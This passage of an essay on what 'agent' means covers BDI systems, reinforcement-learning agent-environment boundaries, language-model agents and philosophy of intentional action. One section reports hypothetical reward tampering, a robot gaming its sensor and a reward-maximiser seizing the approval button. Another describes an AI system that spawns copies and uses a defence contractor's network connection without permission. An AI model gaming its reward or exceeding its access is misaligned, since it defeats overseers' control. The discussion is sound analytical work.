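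Rao and Georgeff also had an engineering argument for intentions, which they illustrated with OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Suppose the system has worked out the best landing order for the incoming aircraft, and then the wind changes. Under classical decision theory, it should work out the order again, but the wind may change once more before it finishes. An ordinary program would carry on with the original order even if some aircraft could no longer keep to it. Their solution was to store the chosen order as an intention and reconsider it only after a significant change.

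The basic program repeats a loop:

1. Look at recent events and list the available options.
2. Choose some of the options.
3. Add the chosen options to the intentions.
4. Carry out any action that is due now.
5. Collect new events from outside, which update the beliefs.
6. Drop any desires and intentions that the system has achieved or can no longer achieve.

Designers can choose how firmly an agent keeps to its plan. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its plan. A "single-minded" agent will give up a plan when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one will also do so when its desires change. The part of OASIS that sequenced the aircraft was single-minded. It kept to its landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or stopped believing that the next one could arrive on time. It did not recalculate when the wind changed if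 every aircraft could still meet its landing time.

### Does a data structure named "intention" do what an intention does?

Calling a data structure an "intention" does not prove that the program has intentions. If the programmers had called the structure "F112", OASIS would have landed the same aircraft in the same order. A program could also set a variable called "intention" and never read it, so that the variable had no effect on the program's behavior.

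The structure in OASIS determines which landing order the system follows, controls what happens next, and stops the system from reconsidering the order every time the wind shifts. In the working systems that Rao and Georgeff describe, a plan can also contain subgoals, and adopting the plan commits the system to finding ways of achieving them. These structures therefore do much of what an intention does for someone who is set on catching a train. The word "intention" fits them better than it fits anything in a chess engine that starts afresh at every move.

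The match is looser by Shoham's standard that a component should obey the theory that justifies its label. Rao and Georgeff had a detailed logical theory of intention, but they admitted that a program built directly on it would need procedures that no computer can carry out. The systems they built simplified the theory heavily.

A system can also have something that works like an intention without being a planning agent. A BDI system, for example, may adopt a ready-made plan because the plan's trigger and preconditions match the situation, without predicting what the plan will lead to. Whether such a system would also act intentionally depends on whether an intention is anything more than a state with the right role. The software researchers could build systems for landing aircraft without settling that question.

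### Objections to the word

Some critics thought the word itself did harm. In 1995 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation*. He argued that an "autonomous agent" and an ordinary filtering program differ only in the psychology of the person using them, and that people who believe a program is smart lower their standards to make it look smart. In *My Problem with Agents*, he worried that agents would do to the web what commercials had done to television.

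Maes, who debated Lanier online, told the online magazine Edge that most of her laboratory's agents were not personified. Some were very simple, like a monitor that tracks the milk in a fridge. Others weren't necessarily smart themselves, but passed on solutions from people who had already faced the same problem.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, challenged Maes on related points in public debates in 1997. He favoured interfaces that show people their options and let them act on these directly, so that users can predict what the software will do and remain responsible for the results. Maes replied that people had too many tasks and too much changing information to manage every step themselves, and that agents could work alongside the interfaces Shneiderman wanted.

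Maes's reply is a good case for delegating work to software, but it doesn't depend on the word "agent", and "filter" or "monitor" would often work as well. But Lanier's claim about psychology is too strong. A program that keeps running and changes its behaviour in response to the results of its own actions differs from one that a user runs by hand, whatever the user believes about it. Franklin and Graesser's payroll test tests for this difference.

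### The dispute returns

Language models have revived the argument. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) includes a table of competing definitions from the 1990s to the present, much like Franklin and Graesser's collection. Brinnae Bent's *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* cites two papers from a prominent AI conference as an example. The "agents" are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions in one paper, and systems that learn tasks such as hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning in the other. Bent complains that tests of "agents" now measure different things, depending on what their makers assume an agent is.

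Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and maintain a representation of the environment that affects its decisions. Systems that meet all three fall somewhere on a scale of "agenticness". A thermostat warms the room and may store a bit of information, but it does not qualify because it doesn't plan.

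In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Vicent Botti wants researchers to go back to the older terms. Botti argues that what people now call "agentic AI" is what researchers in the 1990s called an intelligent agent, and that "multiagentic" systems are just multi-agent systems. His examples of agents include a thermostat. He fears that newcomers who don't recognise that these are old ideas will struggle with problems of communication and coordination that others have studied for decades. But he also sees a real advance in language models, which can break an arbitrary instruction into steps, whereas a traditional BDI agent is limited to a fixed library of plans.

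Ian Foster's definition in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* is "deliberately restrictive". A system counts as an agent only if it generates its courses of action while running. This excludes Kubernetes operators, which are programs that keep a group of computers in a desired state by applying corrections a developer wrote in advance. It excludes thermostats for the same reason. Foster places traditional planners one step short of full agency, because they search within a model that engineers have supplied. Even OASIS would probably not qualify by this standard.

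Other new definitions also exclude thermostats. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires five elements, including some way of weighing what matters in the present situation, and a thermostat doesn't have them all. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word for systems that deliberate using a model of the world, though it allows that other fields may need other concepts.

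Some researchers have settled for less demanding definitions. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeats a popular one, that a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also treats the loop as essential, and accepts that chess engines and rule-based automation have one. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a closed loop separates agents from fixed scripts that don't revise their behaviour as their observations change. This requirement is close to the fifth condition that Franklin and Graesser set thirty years earlier.

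Several of these definitions give different results for the same three systems:

| Definition | Payroll program | Thermostat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | yes | yes | yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | no | yes | yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | doubtful | no | yes |
| Bent | no | no | yes |
| Foster | no | no | yes, if it keeps a memory |

The definitions differ on whether the simple systems are agents, but all of them count the language-model agent as one. None of them requires an agent to act for reasons, so a researcher can accept any row of the table and still deny that the language-model agent is an agent in the thick sense.

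## Where does a reinforcement-learning agent end and its environment begin?

Most definitions of "agent" in computer science mention an environment but leave the boundary between the two undefined. Hardly anyone would notice this omission with a thermostat, but it is harder to ignore in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system to accumulate as much reward as possible. Researchers have to specify exactly what passes between the agent and its environment before they can train anything.

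### The loop of state, action and reward

The standard description comes from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. In its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At time *t* the agent receives a state, *S*ₜ, and chooses an action, *A*ₜ. One step later the environment returns a reward, *R*ₜ₊₁, and a new state, *S*ₜ₊₁. The exchange produces a sequence:

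*S*₀, *A*₀, *R*₁, *S*₁, *A*₁, *R*₂, *S*₂, …

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on the states it receives. A function *p*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*) describes the environment by giving the probability that the next state will be *s*′ and the reward will be *r* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process (MDP). The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

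One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The robot has an arm, a gripper and a navigation system, but these are not part of the agent, which only chooses whether to search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. The agent knows only whether the battery is high or low. Each can earns a reward of 1, and a flat battery earns a reward of −3 because somebody has to rescue the robot. A short sequence of states, actions and rewards might be: high, search, 2, low, recharge, 0, high.

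Sutton and Barto explain in a footnote that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' terms "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because their terms are "meaningful to a wider audience". They are therefore not claiming that a controller acts for reasons when they call it an agent. But a wider audience understands "agent" from the way people talk about one another, so the word may lead readers to wonder what the system wants, which few would do if it were called a controller.

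### What the agent cannot change

Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually count as environment, and so do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. For example, a control program can choose what voltage to send to a motor, but it cannot choose how far the arm will move, because the joint may be stiff or the load heavy.

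The computation of reward also counts as part of the environment, even when it happens inside the robot's casing. Reward defines the task, so Sutton and Barto hold that the agent must not be able to change it at will. Russell and Norvig similarly keep the performance measure outside the agent. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent can know exactly how its environment works and still fail at its task, as a person can with a Rubik's cube.

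Other textbooks count the body as part of the agent. In *Agents and Environments*, Poole and Mackworth write that an agent consists of a body and a controller. If a robot's arm breaks, their agent is damaged, whereas Sutton and Barto's agent is intact and faces a harder environment. Pure software has no body, but *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that it may still be unclear which parts of the code are the agent, especially if the programmer wrote everything as one long series of instructions.

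Sutton and Barto set their readers an exercise about how to define a driver's actions. The actions could be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches that move the driver's limbs, or choices about where to go. The reader has to decide whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether it is a free choice.

Applying the boundary rule strictly keeps moving the line inward. Drivers cannot set the forces on their tyres arbitrarily, because the road may be icy. They cannot fully control their legs either, since they may get cramp. Sutton and Barto say that, in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards fixes the boundary. A tyre engineer and a delivery company would choose different ones. If the company treats "go to the warehouse" as an action, it assumes that the agent can choose this freely, and everything that might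 go wrong on the way, including the driver's steering, becomes part of the environment. One robot can also contain several agents. A high-level agent might decide where to go, and its decision would then be part of the state that a lower-level agent receives.

### Jiang's example

The choice of boundary can change what counts as a state, even when the system stays the same. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examined such a case. Programs that learn to play Atari games often shrink the screen image before analysing it. Researchers can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent, and the program will run identically. But some different screens may look the same once shrunk. If the shrinking is part of the agent, these screens are different states, which may differ in how much reward the agent can expect, but if it is part of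 the environment, they are a single state.

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, called contexts, and only one action. The action gives a reward of 1 in one context and 0 in the other, and the learner predicts 0.5 for both. For instance, a machine might have a lamp that glows red or green at random, and a lever that gives a reward of 1 when the lamp is red and 0 when it is green. The learner sees the lamp through a black-and-white camera on which the two colours look the same.

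If the camera is part of the agent, the environment has two contexts, and the agent's prediction of 0.5 is wrong in both. If the camera is part of the environment, the agent receives the same grey picture every time, and the lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The prediction is then correct, because 0.5 is the average reward.

A standard guarantee in the theory of reinforcement learning says that the learner's average reward will be at least

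*v*\* − 2√(*C*(*ε* + *ε*ₐ))

Here *v*\* is the best average reward that any policy could earn, which is 0.5 because there is only one lever. *C* depends on how thoroughly the training data cover the available actions, and equals 1 in this example. *ε* is the error from imperfect training, which Jiang sets to 0. *ε*ₐ is the average squared difference between the correct predictions and the best ones the learner can make.

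- **Camera in the environment:** the prediction is correct, so *ε*ₐ = 0 and the guarantee is 0.5.
- **Camera in the agent:** *ε*ₐ = ½(1 − 0.5)² + ½(0 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

A guarantee of −0.5 is useless, since no pull of the lever can give a reward below 0. Redrawing the boundary changes the theorem's guarantee, but the learner averages 0.5 under both descriptions, and Jiang shows that the learning procedure does not depend on the boundary. Jiang also derives another guarantee, which is 0.5 wherever the boundary is drawn. It requires the predictions to be right, roughly, on average across the situations the learner meets, instead of in each one.

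The boundary can also affect what counts as doing well. Suppose the machine had a second lever that gave a reward of 1 on green and 0 on red. With the camera inside the agent, the best possible average reward is 1, because a policy that responded to the colour would earn the reward every time. The learner falls well short of that. With the camera outside, the best possible average is 0.5, and the learner achieves it. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happens but disagree about whether the learner is a poor agent or a perfect one, because they draw the boundary in different places.

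### A field without a standard agent

Anna Harutyunyan, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, took up the question in a 2020 essay called "What is an agent?". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, report its point about boundaries with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick. One could plausibly draw the line around the person alone or around the person and the stick, depending on the activity. People who feel their way across a dark room with a stick are using it much as they would use a hand, while for a shopper choosing between sticks it is just an object. (Abel and Barreto's paper goes on to argue that agency as a whole depends on a frame of reference, which is a much stronger claim.)

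Harutyunyan also complained that the field has no standard model of an agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) develop this complaint in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Any researcher can give the MDP as a standard mathematical model of an environment. If asked for a standard model of an agent, they might name a popular learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. But Q-learning is one way to build an agent, whereas the MDP describes a whole class of environments. As a result, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue, researchers struggle even to define "model-based" and "model-free" agents precisely.

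*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which Abel also co-wrote, does define an agent, as a function from histories to probabilities of actions. This is Russell and Norvig's agent function with chance added, and the paper treats "agent" and "policy" as the same thing. The definition starts from an interface, meaning a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations, so someone has to choose the boundary before defining the agent. It also doesn't specify what is inside the agent.

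In March 2026, Abel presented a model that partly fills this gap. As Hadi reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, the modeled agent has a limited number of internal states, a rule for updating them, and a policy that maps each state to an action. A thermostat that stores its last command fits this model with two internal states. The model might well help theorists compare agents with different amounts of memory, but it still describes agents in the thin sense.

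The other two "dogmas" are treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, and assuming that maximising reward can express every goal. Sutton and Barto's chapter calls the second the "reward hypothesis". *Three Dogmas* cites a proof that a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five conditions. One of them, completeness, requires every pair of outcomes to be ranked, with ties allowed. Somebody who cannot say how a walk on the beach compares with breakfast does not have complete preferences. So a designer who writes down a reward may have to simplify the goal, and the simplified version then counts as part of the environment.

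### Boundaries that move

Even a well-chosen boundary may not stay useful. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can shift as the agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a beginner driver presses the clutch and waits to see what the car does. After a year, the driver treats pulling away as a single action and hardly thinks about the clutch.

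Other agents complicate matters. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, studies several agents that learn in the same world and describes that world as it appears to one of them. If the others keep their policies fixed for a while, the theorist can fold them into the environment:

*P*ₑ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) π*ₑ*(*b* | *s*)

The sum runs over every combination of actions, *b*, that the other agents might take, and π*ₑ* gives the probability of each combination during episode *e*. Suppose a delivery robot can get through a doorway only if a second robot gives way. If the second robot does so nine times in ten, the first robot gets through with probability 0.9. After further learning, the second robot gives way only half the time, and the probability drops to 0.5. The first robot's environment has changed, even though the building and the physics are the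 same.

Habits that used to lead to success can therefore stop working. Malenfant proves that a useful pattern of behaviour will survive for at least a certain time, which is inversely proportional to how fast the other agents learn. Malenfant says such learning "makes the boundary move". That describes the doorway example slightly loosely, because the second robot is outside the first throughout, and the change is in how the environment behaves.

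Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, object to strictly separating the agent from its environment. They discuss an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Critics reply that relying on an object does not make it part of one's mind, and that the marks in a notebook are "dead symbols".

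Sutton and Barto's rule gives a strange answer for Otto and Inga. Otto can write what he likes in his notebook, but Inga cannot forget the address at will, so her memory seems less a part of the agent than his notebook does. The rule works for engineers who have already decided which choices they want a system to learn, but it is not a theory of where a person ends.

Harutyunyan and colleagues are more interested in how agents arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. Expert Tetris players, for example, rotate a falling piece on the screen when they could do it in their heads. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that reward alone does not explain such behaviour well when the current state leaves out relevant information. They propose a second principle, so far only a sketch, called "coherence", meaning a good fit between agent and environment. A defender of the standard view could reply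 that tidy surroundings lead to more reward later. They accept that this may be true, but deny that agents tidy for that reason.

### When the agent is part of the world

All these boundaries separate an agent from a world that it acts on from outside, but no physical system is outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. Emmy lives inside the world that she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it in her head, and she is made of the same kinds of parts, so events in it can alter her.

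The boundary can affect what an agent should do, as well as what a theorist can prove. Suppose Emmy is a robot with an exact copy in another room. Each must choose to share or to grab, without communicating. Each gets 3 if both share and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, she gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If Emmy thinks she controls only her own choice, she will grab, because that gets her more whatever the other robot does. If she thinks she is choosing for both copies, because they run the same program on the same inputs, she will share, since 3 is more than 1. Demski and Garrabrant note that the answer depends on how she draws the boundary around "yourself". Decision theorists still disagree about which answer is right.

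A system that can reason about its own program has another problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a $5 or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 only if it can prove that doing so pays more. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more. This happens because if the agent takes the $5, the statement "the agent takes the $10" is false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, including that the $10 would have been worth nothing. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, the agent can prove this before it chooses. Alexei doesn't have this problem, because his own choice is not one of the facts in the game.

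Rewards are also part of the physical world. Sutton and Barto stipulate that the agent cannot change its reward arbitrarily, but the actual wiring may allow it to. Suppose the can-collecting robot earns a point whenever something passes a sensor in its bin. If its only actions are to search, wait and recharge, it cannot cheat. If its designers also let it learn to control the arm directly, it could earn points by waving the gripper in front of the sensor. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, programmers press a button when they approve of what a system does. A sufficiently capable reward-maximiser would get more reward by seizing the button than by pleasing the programmers.

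One response is to have the agent judge each plan by its current standard. A plan to tamper with that standard then gets a low score, unless the standard favours tampering. Demski and Garrabrant think this removes the incentive to seize the button, but the designers still have to specify a standard that captures what they want.

The reinforcement-learning loop of states, actions and rewards does not represent damage to the agent's own memory. A robot that drives into a puddle, for example, may damage the chip that stores its policy. The omission does no harm for a chess program whose only actions are legal moves.

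### What is the agent in a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is often closer to Emmy's position than to Alexei's. If it can run commands on the computer that stores its notes, it may be able to rewrite them. It is also unusually hard to say what the agent is. It could be the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, or a single running copy of the model. People also use "agent" for the model together with its tools and instructions, or for a group of copies working together.

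The agent is small under Sutton and Barto's rule. The running model chooses the next piece of text, but its instructions and the results of its commands come from outside, and it normally cannot change even its weights during a task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* defines the agent more broadly, as the whole system that perceives, keeps track of its state, decides, acts and adapts to feedback. This includes the software that saves notes and carries out commands, but not the user's goal.

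Each boundary suits some purposes and not others:

| What counts as the agent | Where this helps | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Comparing one model with another | The same weights can serve thousands of users with conflicting aims |
| One running copy | Finding out which process deleted a file | The task may continue from saved notes after the copy stops |
| The model with its tools and instructions | Predicting how a product will behave | The owner can replace the model and keep the product's name |
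| A group of copies | Explaining work that the copies divided among themselves | Copies may have different information or conflicting instructions |

The law may have to choose where to draw an AI agent's boundaries. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who lets an AI system speed up a slow internet connection. The system starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the change. The paper's question is how many AI actors there were. The original and its copies alone could count as one agent or as eighteen. Physical hardware doesn't settle the count, since even a single conversation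 may move between chips in different parts of the world.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to trace an AI's actions to a responsible human and to tell AI systems apart by their goals. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI systems, that could hold property and be sued. Every official act would need the company's digital certificate. They expect the systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, so that each company would come to behave like a single agent. That prediction is speculative, but a court could at least use the certificate to identify whose assets were at stake, even if the systems running the company never agreed.

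People who mix up these boundaries can equivocate even when they all use "agent" in the thin sense. Suppose a newspaper runs two copies of the same model and tells one to argue for a new runway and the other to argue against it. Someone watching only the second copy could fairly report that the agent is trying to stop the runway. But they would be wrong to conclude that the model is trying to stop it, because the same weights are also producing the case in favour.

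## What do philosophers mean by acting intentionally and for a reason?

In reinforcement learning, an action is whatever the agent sends to its environment. Philosophers of action use a narrower notion, which they often introduce with the example of a raised arm. A woman's arm can go up because she raises it, because a doctor lifts it, or because a muscle goes into spasm. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if you subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it, a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) calls "notorious".

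A common answer is that a woman who raises her arm does so intentionally, and usually for a reason, such as to stop a bus. This answer helps only if we can explain what "intentionally" means. Most later philosophers have started from two explanations, one by Elizabeth Anscombe and one by Donald Davidson.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who fills a kettle at midnight can answer "to make tea". Someone who knocked a cup off the table because a noise startled him can also say why it happened, but he gives a cause and not a reason. Anscombe saw that this definition might be circular, since "reason for acting" is about as hard to explain as "intentional". So she looked at the range of answers people give.

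Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, describes three kinds of reply which show that the question does not apply:

- **"I didn't know I was doing that."** A man sprays his lawn with what he takes to be weedkiller, and a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer. He is spraying the lawn intentionally, but he is not spraying grass killer intentionally.
- **"It was involuntary."** Anscombe's example is the jerk that sometimes goes through the whole body as a person falls asleep.
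- **A reply that gives only evidence or a cause.** "I'm going to fail the exam, because I haven't opened a book" is a prediction. "I'm going to fail the exam, because I want to annoy my father" expresses an intention.

Anscombe thought that someone who is asked why they are doing something can answer "No particular reason" and still be acting intentionally, as when people doodle. She compared this to answering "None" when asked how much money is in one's pocket, which also answers the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to her the view that acting intentionally and acting for a reason are the same thing, but Singh's reading that they differ fits the remark about money better. Anscombe did think that if everyone always answered "No particular reason", there would be no intentional action.

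In her best-known example, a man is pumping poisoned water into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm to pump, pumping to fill the tank, and filling the tank to kill the people in the house. Each of these answers to the question "Why?" redescribes what he is already doing and also gives an intention with which he does it.

Suppose instead that the man knows about the poison but doesn't care, and says he is only doing the job he is paid for. According to Anscombe, this answer falls outside the range that makes an action intentional, so he isn't poisoning the household intentionally. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he poisons them intentionally without intending to. Most people would blame him in either case, which may be why their intuitions about the word "intentionally" are so unsteady.

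Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without watching themselves. She imagined a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that if the basket and the list don't match, the shopper corrects the basket, while the detective corrects his list. A person's knowledge of her own intentional action is more like the shopper's list than the detective's. Davidson thought this went too far, because a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the last one is coming out.

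### Davidson's reasons as causes

In a 1963 paper, later reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson argued that someone who acts for a reason has two mental states. One is a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The other is a belief that what she is doing is an action of that kind. Davidson called this pair a "primary reason". For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it.

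The pair justifies the action only in the weak sense that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it. Even a terrible reason can justify an action in this sense. Davidson mentions a man who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint and finally does, without ever thinking it worth doing.

Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action. His argument concerns what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. Suppose a woman gives Charles a fatal dose of poison. She wants to spare him pain, and she also wants him out of the way. Either desire, together with a belief about the poison, would make sense of what she does, but only one may have moved her, and she may be wrong about which. Davidson asked what, other than causing the action, could distinguish the reason she acted on from one she merely had.

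Many philosophers in 1963 thought that reasons could not cause actions. One objection was that causes fall under laws, and there is no law that people who want light flip switches. Davidson replied that one can see a rock break a window without knowing any law about which rocks break which windows. There may be a law that covers the event, but it need not use everyday terms. For example, if a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, a law covering the two events would not mention newspaper pages.

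Anscombe was not persuaded by Davidson's causal account. On Singh's reading, she thought that a reason interprets an action by showing what made sense of it to the person acting, and that this kind of explanation does not reduce to a causal one. A man who says "he killed my brother" is presenting his own act as revenge, not reporting what went on in his mind beforehand. This is a fair description of how people talk about revenge, but Davidson's account also offers an answer to a question it leaves open, which is what would make it true that the man killed for revenge and not for money if he also stood to inherit.

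### One event under several descriptions

A man flips a switch, turns on the light, and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler outside. Davidson thought that the man does one thing, which can be described in four ways. His desire for light explains why he flips the switch but not why he alerts the prowler. His action is therefore intentional under the description "flipping the switch" and unintentional under the description "alerting the prowler".

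Whether an event is an action does not vary with how it is described. In 1971, Davidson proposed that someone is the agent of an event if what he does is intentional under at least one description. So the man did alert the prowler, though not intentionally. Similarly, if a woman tips out her coffee on purpose, spilling it is her action. It is still her action if she tips it out thinking it is tea, although she didn't mean to spill coffee. But if somebody jogs her elbow, the spill is not her action, because there is no description under which she spilled the coffee intentionally.

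According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman held instead that the man with the switch performs four actions, each generating the next. The encyclopedia adds that how we count actions makes little difference to other questions about agency.

### The standard theory and its third condition

Davidson's paper is the basis for what philosophers call the standard theory of action. Roughly, an event is an intentional action, done for a reason, if and only if:

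1. The agent has mental states, such as a desire and a belief or an intention, that make the event reasonable from the agent's point of view.
2. Those states cause the event.
3. They cause it in the right way.

The third condition is needed because the first two can hold even when an act is not intentional. In a case from Roderick Chisholm, a man intends to kill his uncle and inherit a fortune. As he drives to the uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His desire for his uncle's death caused the drive that killed the uncle, but the killing was not intentional.

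Davidson's own example is worse for the theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do that by loosening his hold. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands go slack, and the other man falls. The nephew drives his car intentionally, but the climber doesn't act at all when his hands go slack. It would not help to add that the want and belief made him want to loosen his hold, because that second want could unnerve him too.

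Philosophers call such sequences deviant causal chains. The third condition excludes them by requiring the "right way", but it doesn't say what the right way is. Davidson despaired of spelling it out, and he came to treat the theory as giving only necessary conditions. This weakened the theory, because necessary conditions can only show that something is not an intentional action.

### Attempts to repair it

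The nephew looks like the easier case, because several philosophers have required that events follow the agent's plan, at least roughly. The nephew planned to reach the house and then kill his uncle, and things didn't happen that way.

In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) objects to this repair using a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Di Nucci argues that adding "by hitting him in the chest" to the gunman's intention changes the example, and that new accidents can always defeat the more detailed plan. For instance, the bullet might hit a protective vest and knock the victim onto a knife. The complaint about changing the example is weak, since anyone who aims a gun at someone already expects the bullet to cause the harm. Another of Di Nucci's cases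 is harder to answer. The bullet goes exactly where the gunman planned, but only because an invisible superhero catches it halfway and steers it there. Although every detail of the plan is fulfilled, it still seems wrong to say that the gunman killed his victim intentionally.

Appealing to a plan doesn't solve the climber's case, because opening one's hand is so basic that few people have a plan for how to do it. Markus Schlosser suggested that the climber's mental states must cause the movement because of what they are about. The climber's thoughts are about letting go, but they cause the movement through nervousness, which isn't about anything. Torbjörn Tännsjö replied that ordinary actions also involve movements that don't meet this requirement, since a footballer who kicks a ball makes dozens of small movements that none of his thoughts are about.

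Other philosophers, including Myles Brand and Irving Thalberg, required the intention to keep guiding the movement until it is finished. This seems to me the most promising repair, because this guidance is plainly missing in the climber's case.

If he were letting go on purpose, he would shake the rope free if it snagged on his glove, and he would tighten his grip if he changed his mind. The nervousness that loosens his grip produces neither response.

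Goldman thought that scientists, rather than philosophers, should work out what the "right way" for an action to be caused is. Anscombe thought the whole approach was mistaken because it first treats the action as a mere event and then looks for a cause to attach to it.

### Frankfurt's guidance

In a 1978 essay, "The Problem of Action", Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it beforehand. Di Nucci, who defends this idea, quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the wheel or the brake. The car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready and able to intervene.

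Frankfurt called behaviour "purposive" if it adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise throw it off course, and if a separate mechanism produces the adjustments. Not all purposive behaviour is action. Carter gives Frankfurt's example of a pupil that widens as the light fades. The widening is purposive, but it is guided by the mechanism in the eye, not by the person.

This account explains the climber's case well, because he does not guide the slackening of his hands. It explains less about the nephew's case. He guided his car, so driving it was an action, but that leaves open whether he killed his uncle intentionally. Di Nucci would answer that the nephew had no control over his uncle's death.

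On Frankfurt's account, much simpler creatures can also be agents. In his example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled them, they might move in the same pattern, but the spider would not be walking. Frankfurt thought the same contrast held between a person raising an arm and the arm going up. Since spiders do not deliberate or form intentions, he concluded that intention cannot be what distinguishes the two in people either.

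A defender of the standard theory can reply that the contrast is not quite the same. Perhaps spiders have a simple kind of agency, and the standard theory describes the more complicated kind that involves reasons. On that view, both accounts can be right, but about different things. Frankfurt's still lacks a general rule for telling when a mechanism's guidance counts as the agent's own. (His better-known work on people's desires about their own desires concerns persons, not spiders.)

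### Bratman on intentions as plans

In his 1963 paper, Davidson took "the intention with which" someone acts to be a way of redescribing the action, not the name of a mental state. This account did not allow for an intention that nobody has acted on yet. By 1978 he had come to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. He pointed out that someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never start.

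Michael Bratman thought this still left out what intentions do. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, he argued that an intention settles what a person will do and then shapes their later planning, which neither a desire nor a belief does by itself.

On Monday, Ruth has two invitations for Saturday. Her brother wants help moving house, and her chess club is holding a tournament. She wants to do both and thinks neither is the better choice, but she decides to help her brother. On Tuesday she works out that they will need a van, and she books one. On Wednesday a friend offers her a lift to the tournament. She still wants to play as much as she did on Monday, but she turns the offer down without reconsidering her decision. On Thursday she learns that the van is small, and she plans for two trips. On Friday her brother rings to say that the house sale has fallen through,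 so she reconsiders and calls the chess club.

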